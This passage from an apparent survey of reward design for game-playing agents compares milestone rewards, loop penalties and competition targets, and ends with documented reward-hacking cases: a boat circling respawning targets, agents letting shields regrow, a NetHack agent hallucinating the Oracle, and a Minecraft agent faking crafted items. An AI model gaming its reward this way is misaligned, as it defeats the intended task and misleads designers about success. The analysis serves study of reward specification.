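Some runs with other settings found a simpler version near Pallet Town, where the agent fought wild Pokémon and then went home to be healed by the player's mother. This happened in at least one of the five runs for each of three settings, in which the agent started with Charmander (a fire-type Pokémon), had a memory, or chose its own starter. The next table compares agents with and without the healing reward.

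| Starting Pokémon | Reached Cerulean City with healing reward | Without healing reward | Heals per episode with the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squirtle | 85% ± 10 | 91% ± 10 | 13 |
| Squirtle, fast text and no battle animations | 93% ± 10 | 73% ± 30 | 48 |
| Charmander | 53% ± 40 | 88% ± 10 | 26 |
| Bulbasaur | 0% ± 0 | 26% ± 20 | 399 |
| Agent's own choice | 75% ± 40 | 45% ± 30 | 34 |

Removing the healing reward seems to have helped some versions and hurt others, though most of these differences are uncertain. A designer who had tested only the Squirtle baseline would probably have kept the reward, because those agents typically avoided the exploit. Bulbasaur could collect the same reward repeatedly because it had a move that Squirtle lacked.

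### Why the agent chose Charmander

In another version, the agent started earlier in the game and picked its own Pokémon. It consistently chose Charmander, although Squirtle is the best of the three against Brock's rock-type Pokémon. Pleines and colleagues attribute this to distance. Reaching Squirtle takes one more action than reaching Charmander, and reaching Bulbasaur takes two more.

One action matters because of the discount factor, which was 0.997. A common rule of thumb for how far ahead such an agent looks, called the effective horizon, is

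$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} = \frac{1}{1-0.997} \approx 333 \text{ steps}$$

Beating Brock takes more than 3,000 steps, so discounting reduces the 2 points for the victory to about 0.0002 at the time the agent picks its Pokémon. Picking a Pokémon earns 2 points for the event and another 2.5 for its five levels, so delaying the pick by one step loses about 0.0135. Under these rewards, even a guaranteed win against Brock would not justify one extra button press before the pick. Another 100 points straight after the victory would add only about 0.012.

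With a discount factor of 0.9995, the win would be worth about 0.45 at the start, and the extra step would reduce the return by about 0.002. Choosing Squirtle would then be worthwhile if it improved the chance of beating Brock by half a percentage point. Pleines and colleagues tried values from 0.99 to 0.9995 before settling on 0.997, but they don't report whether the choice of starter changed.

Their explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect because they didn't move the Pokémon or compare the choice under different discount factors. PPO also learned from stretches of 2,048 steps, so the choice and its effect on the battle with Brock never fell within the same stretch.

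Charmander slowed agents down more than it lowered their success rate. Without the healing reward, agents with Charmander beat Brock in 94% of episodes, compared with 99% for Squirtle. They needed about 11,700 steps, more than twice the 5,500 for Squirtle.

### Penalties for going in circles

Another way to deal with loops is to detect and punish them. Mudireddy and Patibandla did this in PokeRL, after finding that their agents paced between two squares to collect small movement rewards.

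PokeRL gives 1 point for moving to a new tile, 0.5 for visiting a position for the first time, and 0.2 times the distance moved. Larger rewards include 10 for moving to a new map, 5 for entering a map for the first time in an episode, 20 for reaching tall grass, and 50 for catching a Pokémon or winning the battle against the rival. The agent can earn the distance reward repeatedly, which encourages it to pace back and forth.

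PokeRL penalises an agent for visiting the same square more than three times, and the penalty grows after the fifth visit. It also penalises repeating patterns in the last 20 actions, returning to recent positions, and pressing the same button several times in a row. It deducts 0.1 points for a streak of more than three presses and a further 0.2 for a streak of more than five. Mudireddy and Patibandla kept the penalties small because harsher ones had made training collapse.

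After Mudireddy and Patibandla added loop penalties, the share of episodes with loops fell from 41.2% to 4.7% in samples of 1,000 episodes. They counted a loop if the agent visited one position more than ten times or triggered the pattern detector more than 20 times. The agent was also penalized for repeated visits and detected patterns, so it was trained directly to avoid much of what this statistic measures. The drop shows that the penalties changed the agent's behaviour, but Mudireddy and Patibandla don't give success rates for agents without the penalties, so it's unclear whether the agent finished more tasks. They also didn't test the simpler remedy of not rewarding distance.

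### Learning which milestones depend on each other

The Pokémon Red agents received milestone rewards but had no separate mechanism for working out how one milestone leads to another. In 2023, Zhou and Garg built such a mechanism, an algorithm called Structured Exploration with Achievements (SEA). It infers the order of the milestones from recorded play, then uses that order to choose what to practise.

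SEA first has to identify the achievements, because every reward in Crafter is 1, whatever the agent did to earn it. Crafter rewards each achievement only once per episode, so two rewards in the same episode must come from different achievements. SEA trains a neural network to describe these rewards as differently as possible, then groups similar descriptions from different episodes. With a million steps of recorded play, it sorted the 17 achievements in the data almost perfectly. The method would fail if an agent could earn the same reward repeatedly in one episode.

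SEA then infers dependencies, treating achievement A as a prerequisite of B if A came first in nearly every episode in which B happened. For example, if agents always place a table before making a pickaxe, the table becomes a prerequisite of the pickaxe. This method can also produce false prerequisites. If agents always drank before mining iron, water would look necessary for iron. In Crafter, SEA's dependency graph differed from the true one in 11 of 272 entries. A false prerequisite may add an unnecessary task, but it doesn't put the achievements in an impossible order.

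SEA then picks an unfinished achievement whose prerequisites the agent has already met, and trains a policy that is rewarded only for that target. It sometimes explores from there for achievements missing from the data. This shortens the search because the agent doesn't have to rediscover the earlier steps by chance.

The recorded play came from IMPALA, the standard learning agent that almost never reached the four hardest achievements: defeating a zombie, making the two iron tools, and collecting a diamond. Zombies are hard in this version because the agent needs a strong enough weapon to hurt them. Zhou and Garg compared SEA, which used 500 million steps including those for the recordings, with an IMPALA agent trained for a billion steps. SEA's average success rate on the four hard achievements was 49.3%, compared with 0% for IMPALA. SEA collected diamonds in 4.2% of episodes, with a standard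 deviation of 3.2 points. On the easier achievements, it did slightly worse than IMPALA, at 92.5% compared with 93.9%.

SEA scored 75.5 and IMPALA 38.5 on Crafter's metric, which favours rare achievements. These figures aren't comparable with ordinary Crafter results because Zhou and Garg dropped one achievement, made creatures harder to defeat, removed all damage to the player, and ended episodes after 100 steps without a new achievement.

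### Predicting the next achievement

*Discovering Hierarchical Achievements in Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning* (Moon, Yeom and colleagues, 2023) used the original game and its limit of a million training steps. SEA scored only 1.2 under these conditions, which is unsurprising because its developers had used 200 million steps for recordings alone.

Before trying a new method, Moon and colleagues improved ordinary PPO. They enlarged its network and normalised some of the values it used in training, which raised the score from 8.2 to 15.6, slightly above DreamerV3's 14.8. The rewards stayed the same throughout. Someone comparing two reward designs from different papers could easily mistake this sort of improvement for an effect of the reward.

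The researchers then tested whether PPO had learned anything about the order of the achievements. They froze its network and trained a simple classifier to predict the next achievement from the network's internal representation of the game. The classifier was right 44.9% of the time, well above chance with 22 possible answers, but it was seldom confident.

Their method, achievement distillation, trains the network to make this prediction better. It has three parts:

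- Within an episode, it makes the description of a situation and action resemble that of the next achievement. A situation in which the agent approaches stone with a pickaxe should resemble "collect stone" more than an unrelated moment does.
- Between episodes, it matches achievements that appear to be the same and makes their descriptions similar, so that the network doesn't tie "collect stone" to one particular map.
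- It gives the policy a description of the last achievement as a memory, much as one PokéAgent team gave its network a list of milestones reached.

The classifier's accuracy rose to 73.6% and the Crafter score to 21.8 (standard deviation 1.4 over ten runs), compared with 50.5 for human experts. Adding the three parts in turn raised the score from 15.6 to 19.0, 20.4 and then 21.8. The first part, predicting the next achievement within an episode, helped most. The agents collected iron in just over 3% of episodes, about 20 times as often as DreamerV3, but made iron tools in only about 0.01%.

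Moon and colleagues also tried the method on Heist, a small video game in which the player collects coloured keys to reach a gem, and PPO's score rose from 29.6 to 71.0. In their third test, a custom door-and-key puzzle on a grid, the score rose from 3.3 to 8.0. The method therefore also helped outside Crafter, although in all three tasks one discovery unlocks the next.

### Splitting an attempt at its milestones

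A learning algorithm can also use milestones to identify which part of an attempt went well. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses them this way in a method called BEACON. The method was tested on household chores simulated in text (ALFWorld), science experiments simulated in text (ScienceWorld) and a simulated online shop (WebShop), none of which is a video game.

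The experiments compared BEACON with GRPO, an algorithm that has a language model attempt the same task several times and scores each attempt by its outcome. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. GRPO subtracts the average reward and divides by the standard deviation, so every action in a successful attempt gets a value of about +1.7 and every action in a failed one about −0.6. If a failed attempt found and heated the right object before putting it in the wrong place, GRPO discourages the correct actions too. During training on ALFWorld, between 39% and 47% of attempts reached at least one milestone and then failed.

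BEACON divides each attempt into segments that end at milestones, such as picking up an object. If a segment ends with a milestone at step t_k, the action at an earlier step t gets the reward

$$r_t = R_{\text{ms}}\,\gamma^{\,t_k-t}$$

where R_ms is the milestone reward and γ is 0.95. An action ten steps before the milestone gets about 60% of the reward, and one 50 steps before it gets about 8%. Actions after the last milestone in a failed attempt get nothing. BEACON compares each action's reward with the average for the same segment in other attempts that got that far, then adds GRPO's judgement of the whole attempt.

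With a small language model of 1.5 billion parameters, BEACON succeeded in 91.4% of ALFWorld tasks and GRPO in 72.8%. On the longest tasks the figures were 92.9% and 53.5%. It also led in ScienceWorld, by 45.3% to 21.1%. The ablations tested which parts of the method were responsible:

| Version | ALFWorld success | WebShop success |
|---|---|---|
| Full BEACON | 91.4% | 75.6% |
| Half the milestones missing | 82.8% | 68.3% |
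| Reward only for the step that reaches a milestone | 81.2% | 62.1% |
| Segments split at random places | 74.2% | 57.6% |
| Equal reward for all steps leading to a milestone | 71.8% | 64.1% |
| Final outcome only (GRPO) | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| Milestone segments only | 23.4% | 67.9% |

Random splits were hardly better than GRPO, so most of the gain came from putting the splits where the agent had made progress. Losing half the milestones cost less than nine points on either task. A verifier that misses some milestones can therefore still be useful, at least if the misses are random. (The table gives no standard deviations, so small differences in it may not mean much.)

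When Wang and colleagues removed the comparison of final outcomes, success on ALFWorld fell to 23.4%, far below that of GRPO, which used no milestones. They explain that rewarding segments alone can reinforce actions that reach a milestone but make the task fail later. The same change reduced success much less on WebShop, where milestones such as reaching the right product page lead more directly to a successful purchase.

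BEACON's formula may have contributed to this. It detects a milestone from a single change in the environment and keeps no record of milestones already unlocked. Taken literally, it would reward an agent again for putting an object down and picking it back up. Wang and colleagues don't say that their agents did this.

*Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (Zheng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) compares three kinds of reward for training agents that operate phone apps: rewards for the final outcome, rewards for individual steps as judged by a model, and rewards for both milestones and the outcome. A 3-billion-parameter model that completed 18.1% of tasks in the AndroidWorld benchmark before training completed 26.7% after training with outcome rewards, 27.5% with step rewards, and 31.0% with milestone and outcome rewards. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the results were 39.7%, 36.2% and 44.0%,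 in the same order.

A language model writes the milestones by summarising successful attempts, and revises the list when the agent finds a better route. The software compares the agent's actions with the next milestone on the list and moves on after a match, so the agent can't claim the same milestone twice. The milestone reward shrinks during training, which leaves the final outcome as the main target. Because the method changes all these things together, its lead over the other versions can't be credited to milestones alone.

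### Once or repeatedly, flat or weighted

None of these experiments compares rewarding the same milestones once with rewarding them repeatedly. The healing exploit comes close, but besides being rewarded at a different frequency from events, healing is also easier and usually comes much sooner.

Like MineRL's Treechop task, the arcade game Space Fortress is repetitive enough to suit repeated rewards. In *Learning Time-Sensitive Strategies in Space Fortress*, Agarwal, Hope and Sycara (2018) trained agents on this game, in which the player has three minutes to destroy a fortress as many times as possible. Each time, the player must hit it ten times, at least a quarter of a second apart, then fire two quick shots. Shooting too quickly before the tenth hit resets the count. The original game gives 100 points for destroying the fortress and nothing for the hits before that.

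Agarwal and colleagues added a reward for each hit that weakened the fortress, which the agent could earn again whenever a new fortress appeared. They scored the trained agents with the original system, so extra hits couldn't raise the reported result by themselves. In the easier version of the game, where the ship always points at the fortress, their best agent averaged 2,732 points, compared with 1,810 for human players, who saw a slightly different display. The researchers considered the reward changes essential for reaching human level, but they changed several rewards at once.

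One of those changes made the rewards too uniform. To keep training stable, they reduced every positive reward to 1 and every negative one to −1. The penalties for losing the ship and firing a missile, originally 100 points and 2 points, both became 1, so the agent couldn't learn from them which was worse. The agent could learn the game only after they lowered the missile penalty to 0.05.

None of the experiments covered here compares a flat ladder with a weighted one while keeping everything else the same. Craftax moved from flat to tiered weights after early trials but published no figures for them.

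MineRL's tasks would allow direct tests of both repeated rewards and reward weights. ObtainDiamond and ObtainDiamondDense differ only in whether agents are rewarded again for repeated items, so researchers could train one algorithm on each and evaluate both agents on ObtainDiamond, which rewards each item once. To test weights, they could train one group of agents with MineRL's rewards of 1 to 1,024 and another with 1 point per item. They would then need to compare how often each group obtained each item, because a total reward of 11 means 11 items at 1 point each but only four with MineRL's rewards.

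## What competitors did when a score or a ladder was the target

In a competition, many teams spend months looking for ways to do well on one published target, including some the organisers didn't foresee. Unlike in a controlled experiment, the teams differ in skill, computing power and method, so the results show what people did with a target but not how much of it the target caused. NeurIPS, a large annual machine-learning conference, has hosted competitions with three different targets: NetHack's in-game score, MineRL's weighted items, and PokéAgent's 15 milestones with a clock.

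### NetHack: the in-game score

The NetHack Challenge ran for 144 days in 2021 and received 631 submissions. In *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge*, Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues (2022) explain that they ranked agents first by number of ascensions, then by median in-game score, then by mean score. No agent came close to ascending, so every team tied at zero on the first criterion and the median score decided the order. The sparse-reward problem had reappeared in the ranking, which made the median score the competitors' target.

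NetHack's score depends partly on how deep the player gets, how many enemies they kill, how much gold they collect and what they learn about potions, scrolls and wands. Küttler and colleagues recommended the score as a sensible proxy for gradual progress, although they doubted that maximising it would be enough to win.

A player can win without most of these points. Killing extra monsters and picking up gold are optional, and some experts try to ascend with as low a score as possible. According to Hambro and colleagues, the minimum score for an ascension is 12,200, while the average in a sample of 20,000 winning human games was 6.98 million. Better players usually score higher, but a game that ends in an early death can still outscore a win. About one in 20 of the winning bot's games as a Valkyrie, one of the easier characters, scored more than 30,000, although the bot didn't come close to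 ascending in any of them.

The winner, AutoAscend, was a symbolic agent with hand-written rules and had a median score of 5,300. The best agent in the neural track, RAPH, had a median of roughly 1,800. Even RAPH used hand-written rules for eating, exploring and managing items, and a neural network took over when a monster was near. RAPH's developers trained the network for combat because fighting accounts for most of the in-game score.

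### Staying upstairs and quitting early

Hambro and colleagues write that many teams raised their scores at the expense of getting deeper into the dungeon. Some deliberately kept their agents on the top levels, where weak characters are safer. The organisers don't count these teams, but their plots of the finalists' games suggest that the first and third neural agents stayed on the first level. (Even these agents sometimes fell through a hole or teleported further down.)

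This strategy makes more sense under a median than under a mean. Suppose a cautious agent scores 2,000 in every game. A bolder one goes downstairs, where it dies with 500 points in 60% of games and scores 20,000 in the other 40%. The bold agent has the higher mean, 8,300 compared with 2,000, but its median is 500. A team trying to win the competition would choose the cautious agent.

The organisers also assigned characters at random, which gave teams a reason to concentrate on the weak ones. Moving a Tourist's score from below the median to above it raises the median, while doubling a Valkyrie's score from 30,000 to 60,000 does not. Kakao Brain, whose agent was purely neural, trained separate policies for five roles, including Tourist, Healer and Wizard, with different additional rewards for each.

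More points didn't help once a game was above the median, so a team could save time by making its agent quit. Time mattered because the organisers had a day to run 4,096 games for each final submission, and some agents were too slow to finish them all. Hambro and colleagues found signs of this strategy in the best neural agent, which quit 46% of its games, and in the second-best symbolic agent, which quit 44%.

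Staying on the top levels could also lower an agent's score, because an agent that doesn't explore can run out of food. The organisers think this contributed to the large number of agents that died after fainting from hunger. AutoAscend's developers found that better rules for eating improved its results significantly, especially for characters who aren't built for fighting.

For future competitions, Hambro and colleagues suggest checkpointing achievements, as the NetHack tournament Junethack does. An agent that stayed on the first level would then soon run out of achievements to earn. But if the organisers ranked agents by their median number of achievements, teams would still have little reason to improve their best games, and might still avoid descents that usually failed. BALROG later replaced the in-game score with its own measure of progress.

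### MineRL: a ladder and a rulebook

The MineRL diamond competitions of 2019 to 2021 ranked agents by their average total on the ladder described earlier, in which the diamond is worth 1,024 of the 1,571 points. Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues (2022) say in *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition* that they chose steeply rising rewards as a precaution against agents gaming the target, so that an agent close to a diamond would beat one that reliably collected the early items.

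| Competition | Best score | Diamonds | Hand-coding | Training limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 61.61 | 0 | Hand-coded policies banned | 8 million steps, 6 days |
| 2020 | 39.55 | 0 | Hand-made rewards, actions and observations also banned | 8 million steps, 4 days |
| 2021, research track | 76.97 | 0 | Same bans as in 2020 | 8 million steps, 4 days |
| 2021, intro track | 645.55 | 21 in 100 episodes | Allowed | None |

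For comparison, an agent that got every item up to the furnace in every episode and nothing after it would score 67. Some episodes went further than the average scores indicate. *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2020) reports that the top team in 2019 got as far as the penultimate prerequisite for a diamond, which is an iron ingot if the iron pickaxe counts as the last.

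The organisers wanted general learning methods, so they tried to stop teams from programming their knowledge of Minecraft into the agents. In 2019, for example, teams weren't allowed to write a rule that switched the agent to a different policy once it had collected a certain number of logs. Limits on training time were easy to enforce, but a committee had to read the code to find hand-written behaviour, which took longer than expected. All nine top teams reduced the number of actions available to their agents.

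The 2020 rules, described in *Towards robust and domain agnostic reinforcement learning competitions* (Guss, Milani and colleagues, 2021), went further. They allowed curiosity rewards, which encourage exploration in general, but prohibited bonuses for encountering particular objects. To make the ban harder to evade, the organisers trained a neural network to translate the inventory and the available actions into lists of 64 numbers with no readable meaning, so competitors could no longer look up the number of planks and add a reward when it rose. In the final round, they retrained every entry themselves, with altered textures and game dynamics.

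These measures didn't immediately catch the original 2020 winner, which scored 72.51. The organisers later disqualified the team for breaking the rules, which left 39.55 as the year's best score, lower than the 2019 result. The stricter rules may explain the drop, although Guss and colleagues also blame the pandemic for a fall in submissions.

### What changed when hand-coding was allowed

In 2021 the organisers added an intro track in which teams could use almost any method except changing the game itself. The winning team, WinOrGoHome, gave its agent 20 useful actions and blocked some of them when they made no sense. The team also designed its own, more elaborate rewards to help the agent learn which items depend on which. The agent trained on 2.5 billion frames of the game, about 300 times the research track's limit.

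The best submission found 21 diamonds in 100 episodes and averaged 645.55 points per episode, 215 of them from diamonds. To get the other 431 points, it must have made an iron pickaxe in at least 55 episodes, because the ten items before the pickaxe are worth only 291 points together.

Some of this score was probably luck. The team reports that its final model averaged a little over 560, and the competition kept only each team's highest result. The agent obtained a diamond in about a fifth of the episodes, and at that rate, random variation in the number of diamonds alone gives a 100-episode average a standard error of about 42 points.

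The team X3 came second with a score of 442.38. It hard-coded everything except chopping trees, which the agent learned by imitating human players. According to Kanervisto and colleagues, this division makes sense because it is hard to program an agent to find a tree and walk to it, while an action such as crafting planks takes a single if-then statement.

Crafting was a serious obstacle for the research agents. Many that had made a crafting table never made a wooden pickaxe, which requires placing the table, facing it and choosing the right action. The organisers attribute this to how rarely the pickaxe is made, since an agent needs only one per episode. The training limit allowed about 450 full-length episodes, so even an agent that succeeded every time would collect this reward only about 450 times. WinOrGoHome's intro agent showed no such drop between the crafting table and the wooden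 pickaxe.

WinOrGoHome also entered the research track, where it scored 22.97 and came second to X3's 76.97. Its research agent learned only from recordings of human players, and the team added the current reward to the agent's input to help it distinguish the stages of the task. This gave the agent some of the information in an unlock record without breaking the ban on hand-made features.

The two teams swapped places between the tracks, and WinOrGoHome's score was 28 times as high in the intro track. The comparison shows that the same ladder can produce very different results under different rules, but it doesn't isolate the effect of hand-made rewards, because the intro entry also had readable observations, far more training and a different learning method.

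### PokéAgent: milestones against the clock

The speedrunning track of the 2025 PokéAgent competition placed few restrictions on entrants' methods. The PokéAgent Challenge's *Official Competition Rules* (2025) permit pretrained models and publicly available data and tools, and do not ban hand-made rewards. Prize winners had to supply code that reproduced their result and describe their method for the organisers' paper.

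Of the 22 teams with valid entries, six completed all 15 milestones, so the clock decided their order. Karten and colleagues give times and methods for four of the six:

| Team | Place | Time | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatz | 1 | 40:13 | Programs written by a language model, then imitation and reinforcement learning |
| Hamburg PokéRunners | 2 | 1:14:43 | Reinforcement learning |
| Anthonys | 3 | 1:29:17 | Language model with route-finding software |
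| Deepest | 5 | 2:04:29 | Language model with a written guide and tools |

Heatz started with the subgoals described earlier. For each one, a language model wrote an executable success condition and a program that tried to meet it. When a program failed, the model used a short log instead of a full record of the run to work out what to revise. The model also added, on its own, a search for the shortest path across the local map to some of the programs.

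Once the programs worked reliably, Heatz distilled them into neural networks by training the networks to imitate the programs' successful runs, then improved the networks with reinforcement learning. At first the agent took the program's action instead of its own 10% of the time, and this share gradually fell to zero. The programs gave the agent a way to reach each subgoal from the start, so it didn't have to find one by chance.

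The finished networks played faster than the programs and found improvements that nobody had coded. They took shorter routes, moved through menus more quickly and skipped unnecessary battles with trainers. The team doesn't report a time for the programs alone, so it isn't clear how much time the last stage of training saved.

Hamburg PokéRunners gave its policy the screen image, the player's position and the 38-bit vector of yes-or-no milestone values mentioned earlier. Besides the competition's milestones, the team rewarded the agent for exploring, winning badges, earning money, recovering health, gaining levels and using attacks that did damage. The health reward resembles the one that the Bulbasaur agents exploited in Pokémon Red, but the team doesn't mention a similar problem.

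Every penalty the team tried, including one for each step taken, made play worse. The agent retreated to safe behaviour and stopped making progress. In theory, a constant penalty per step shouldn't change the best policy if every episode has the same length, because every policy loses the same amount. The trouble may have come from how the agent learned, or from episodes that could end early. The team gives no figures for these trials. Mudireddy and Patibandla similarly found that harsh penalties made training collapse, although their small penalties reduced looping.

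Deepest needed the fewest steps, 649 compared with 1,608 for Heatz. Its language model used a guidebook with advice for each milestone, such as choosing Mudkip as the starting Pokémon because it has an advantage against the first gym leader. The agent also had pictures of important buildings to look for, and software that planned routes across the parts of the map it had already seen.

Deepest came fifth because it took about 11.5 seconds per step, while Heatz took 1.5. The organisers count a step each time an agent sends button presses to the game, so one step may include several presses. Deepest would have beaten Heatz if steps had been the main criterion, and the organisers gave Deepest a separate award for efficiency.

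### A running score and a ladder compared

| | NetHack 2021 | MineRL 2021 | PokéAgent 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | In-game score | 12 weighted items, once each | 15 equal milestones, once each |
| Ranking after the final goal | Median, then mean | Mean | Share completed, then time |
| What varied between games | Character and dungeon | World | Battles and timing, on a fixed map |
| Best result | Median of 5,300, no ascension | 21 diamonds in 100 episodes, with hand-coding | All milestones in 40:13 |

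In NetHack, an agent could keep earning points by killing monsters near the start of the game. On the two ladders, repeating an early milestone earned nothing, and the organisers' reports don't describe any team that improved its final result by keeping its agent from advancing. Competitors' agents also handled fights differently under a score than under a ladder. RAPH's developers used their neural network for combat because combat brought in the most points, whereas Heatz's agent learned to avoid battles it didn't need.

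The ladder may not have caused either difference. Heatz's agent had a reason to skip battles because the organisers measured time. If they had counted only milestones, extra battles would not have lowered its score.

The choice of median or mean could also explain much of the caution in NetHack. If MineRL had used the median, WinOrGoHome would have scored 547, the total for every item up to the iron pickaxe, with or without its 21 diamonds. A team in that position might well have had its agent stop at the pickaxe.

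The runner-up in the 2019 MineRL competition learned entirely from human recordings, without playing the game during training, so it never learned by trying to earn the ladder's points. If it headed for the diamond, that was probably because the people it copied had done so. WinOrGoHome's research entry also learned from recordings, but during training it received the ladder's current reward as an input and practised predicting future rewards.

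Pokémon also has the same map and story each time, which makes a prepared route useful, while NetHack and Minecraft generate new worlds. Heatz relied on a language model that could write and debug programs for a whole series of subgoals, which no competitor had in 2021.

A fairer test would run two NetHack competitions with the same rules and computing budget, one ranked by score and the other by a ladder, and assign teams to them at random. It would take less work to re-rank the finalists' recorded games from 2021 by the depth they reached. This could show whether a different team would have won, but not what the teams would have built if they had known depth would count.

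## Documented cases of reward hacking

Published accounts of reward hacking in games usually describe one agent that earned its reward in a way the designers hadn't expected. They are most useful for finding out which part of a design failed. The table sorts eight cases by the part that failed and shows whether two common precautions would have helped: rewarding each event only once per episode, and checking the event in the engine state.

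| Game | What happened | What failed | Would one-time payment have stopped it? | Would an engine-state check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoastRunners | A boat circled to hit targets that reappear | Repeatable payment | Yes | No |
| StarCraft II | Agents let enemy shields recover and shot them down again | Repeatable payment | Yes, if each point of damage counts once | No |
| Pokémon Red | An agent watched flowers and water move | Check based on the picture | No | Yes, using map position |
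| NetHack | An agent hallucinated the character it had to find | Check based on the picture | No | Yes, using the creature's identity |
| Minecraft | An agent obtained a crafting table without making one | Check of the wrong variable | No | Only if it counts crafting events |
| Minecraft | The quickest way to one milestone makes the next one harder | Ladder followed too literally | No | No |
| StarCraft II | Agents left the battlefield and the game's own AI fought for them | Unintended route | No | Not by checking for a win |
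| Pokémon Emerald | A human player corrupted a save file to jump to the ending | Unintended route | No | Not by checking for the ending |

### Rewards that an agent can collect again

The boat-racing game CoastRunners gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for getting around the course. When OpenAI trained an agent on it, its researchers assumed that the score would reflect how well the agent raced. The agent found a lagoon with three targets and circled there, hitting them just as they reappeared. Although it kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way, it scored 20% higher on average than human players, and higher than a boat could by completing the course normally.

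DeepMind (2020) uses CoastRunners to illustrate how shaping rewards can change the best policy if they aren't potential-based. The warning is sound, but according to OpenAI, the points came from the game's own score and were not added to a reward for winning the race.

If each target had given points only once, the agent could have scored only three hits in the lagoon and would have had to leave to earn more. It might still not have finished the race, because nothing rewarded it for crossing the finish line after the last target. Reading the engine state wouldn't have helped, since the boat really did hit the targets.

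Dharna and colleagues report a similar loop in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a benchmark in which a separate learning agent controls each unit in a small army. The designers rewarded agents for damaging an enemy's hit points or shields, but the shields of the Protoss, one of the game's races, grow back. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the designers, says the agents delayed killing these enemies, let their shields recover, and damaged them again.

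Suppose an enemy has 50 shield points and 100 hit points. Agents that kill it straight away earn 150 points of reward. If they strip the shield ten times, letting it grow back in between, and then kill the enemy, they earn 600. The designers could cap the reward for each enemy at 150, or subtract a point for every shield point that grows back. The healing exploit in Pokémon Red relied on the same flaw.

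A capped reward is more flexible than a strict one-time reward when a task requires several copies of an item. The Minecraft experiments in *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* (2026) reward twelve kinds of event on the way to an iron pickaxe, each up to a fixed number of times per episode. Each iron ingot earns 10 points, but only the first three count, which is the number the pickaxe requires. Cobblestone earns 4 points per block, also for the first three only, so an agent that keeps digging stone gets 12 of the 140 possible points.

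### Checks based on the picture

Rewarding an event only once doesn't prevent reward hacking if the software can't detect that the event has already happened. Peter Whidden, who trained an agent on Pokémon Red, initially rewarded it for new screens. His software stored shrunken screen images and gave a reward whenever the current screen didn't closely match any of them. Whidden told Dharna and colleagues that the agent quickly left the first room but then stayed in one part of the starting town, where animated water, flowers and passers-by kept producing new images.

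Each distinct screen earned a reward only once, but animation produced far too many distinct screens. If eight things on the screen move independently and each has four animation frames, a player who stands still can see 4⁸ = 65,536 different screens. Whidden fixed the problem by requiring a bigger difference before a screen counted as new. Pleines and colleagues instead rewarded new map coordinates, which animated flowers don't change.

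A faulty check of the screen also explains the best-known case from NetHack. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, asked a language model which of two in-game messages it preferred, repeated this for many pairs, and turned the answers into a reward for a learning agent. They tested the method on a task that gives 50 points for finding the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down in the dungeon. No earlier method had made meaningful progress on this task without human demonstrations. With the task's own reward added, their agent succeeded in about 30% of episodes. (Dharna and colleagues put it at 40%.)

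When the researchers watched the agent play, they found that it almost never went past the first level. Instead, it did the following:

1. It survived for thousands of steps until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen.
2. It killed the mold and ate the corpse, which made its character hallucinate. The game then showed monsters with the appearance of other creatures.
3. It found another monster and stayed near it without attacking, even if the monster attacked.
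4. If it survived long enough, the game eventually displayed that monster as the Oracle, and the software declared the task complete.

The software tested whether a nearby character appeared to be the Oracle. The Oracle's symbol is normally good evidence that the Oracle is there, but when the player's character is hallucinating, the symbol could belong to any monster. The game still tracks each creature's real identity during a hallucination, so checking that identity would have ruled out a monster that only looked like the Oracle.

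Under the faulty test, an agent is more likely to be rewarded the longer it stays beside a monster. If the game picks one of 400 appearances at random on each turn, an agent that spends 200 turns beside the same monster has about a 39% chance of seeing it as the Oracle at least once, compared with almost no chance for an agent that kills it on the second turn.

Klissarov and colleagues also tried a version of the task in which success counted only if the agent wasn't hallucinating. Their method still worked, though less often. This change blocks the known trick, but it would also reject an agent that reached the real Oracle while hallucinating, and it might miss some other effect that changes how creatures look. Checking the creature's identity avoids both problems.

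The same faulty check had done no visible harm to agents trained only on the task's reward, because they never discovered the trick. A verifier may therefore look reliable for years only because no agent has been good or lucky enough to reach the situation in which it fails. The wording of the language model's instructions also mattered. With a prompt that meant much the same, the new agent learned to go down the dungeon and look for the Oracle.

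### The wrong variable in the game's data

A check that reads the game's own data can still fail if it reads the wrong part. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) describes a Minecraft agent that OpenAI researchers trained to imitate human players in online videos, then improved with reinforcement learning. They rewarded the agent for items leading up to a diamond pickaxe and capped how many of each item earned a reward. They set no cap on diamonds or diamond pickaxes, so that the agent would keep getting them.

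Dharna and colleagues explain how the agent earned milestone rewards for items it hadn't crafted. If a player clicks on an item in Minecraft's recipe book and closes the inventory before the crafting grid fills up, the item can appear in the inventory without being crafted. The player spends no materials and can't use the item. The game doesn't count this as crafting, but the reward software detected the item and gave the reward.

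The agent used the glitch to obtain a crafting table. A crafting table earned a reward only once, but one false reward was enough to teach the wrong behaviour. The researchers suspect this was the main reason agents that started from the general video model never learned even the steps leading up to a pickaxe.

The training environment also recorded in-game statistics, so the software could have checked the number of tables crafted instead of the inventory. It could also have checked whether the agent had used up any planks, since crafting a table consumes them.

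Agents that started from a model specialised in the opening minutes of the game didn't settle for useless tables. They were better at making real ones, which lead to further rewards. Under the published weights, the table is worth 1 point, while the items up to the first diamond pickaxe are worth 40 in total. An agent that can already make tools therefore loses far more than it gains by accepting a useless table. Later milestones that require an earlier one to be real provide some protection against faking it, but only for agents that get far enough to earn them.

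After CoastRunners, OpenAI suggested that imitating people could avoid the need to specify a reward. The Minecraft agent imitated people at first, but the problem returned once the researchers trained it on a reward.

### A ladder followed too literally

The Minecraft ladder could also reward shortsighted play without any glitch. After making a wooden pickaxe, an agent gets the cobblestone reward fastest by digging straight down and leaving its crafting table behind. But it needs a table to make the next tool, a stone pickaxe, so it does better to spend a few seconds picking up the table first. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* calls such a reward deceptive, because the most efficient way to get one item can make the next much harder to get.

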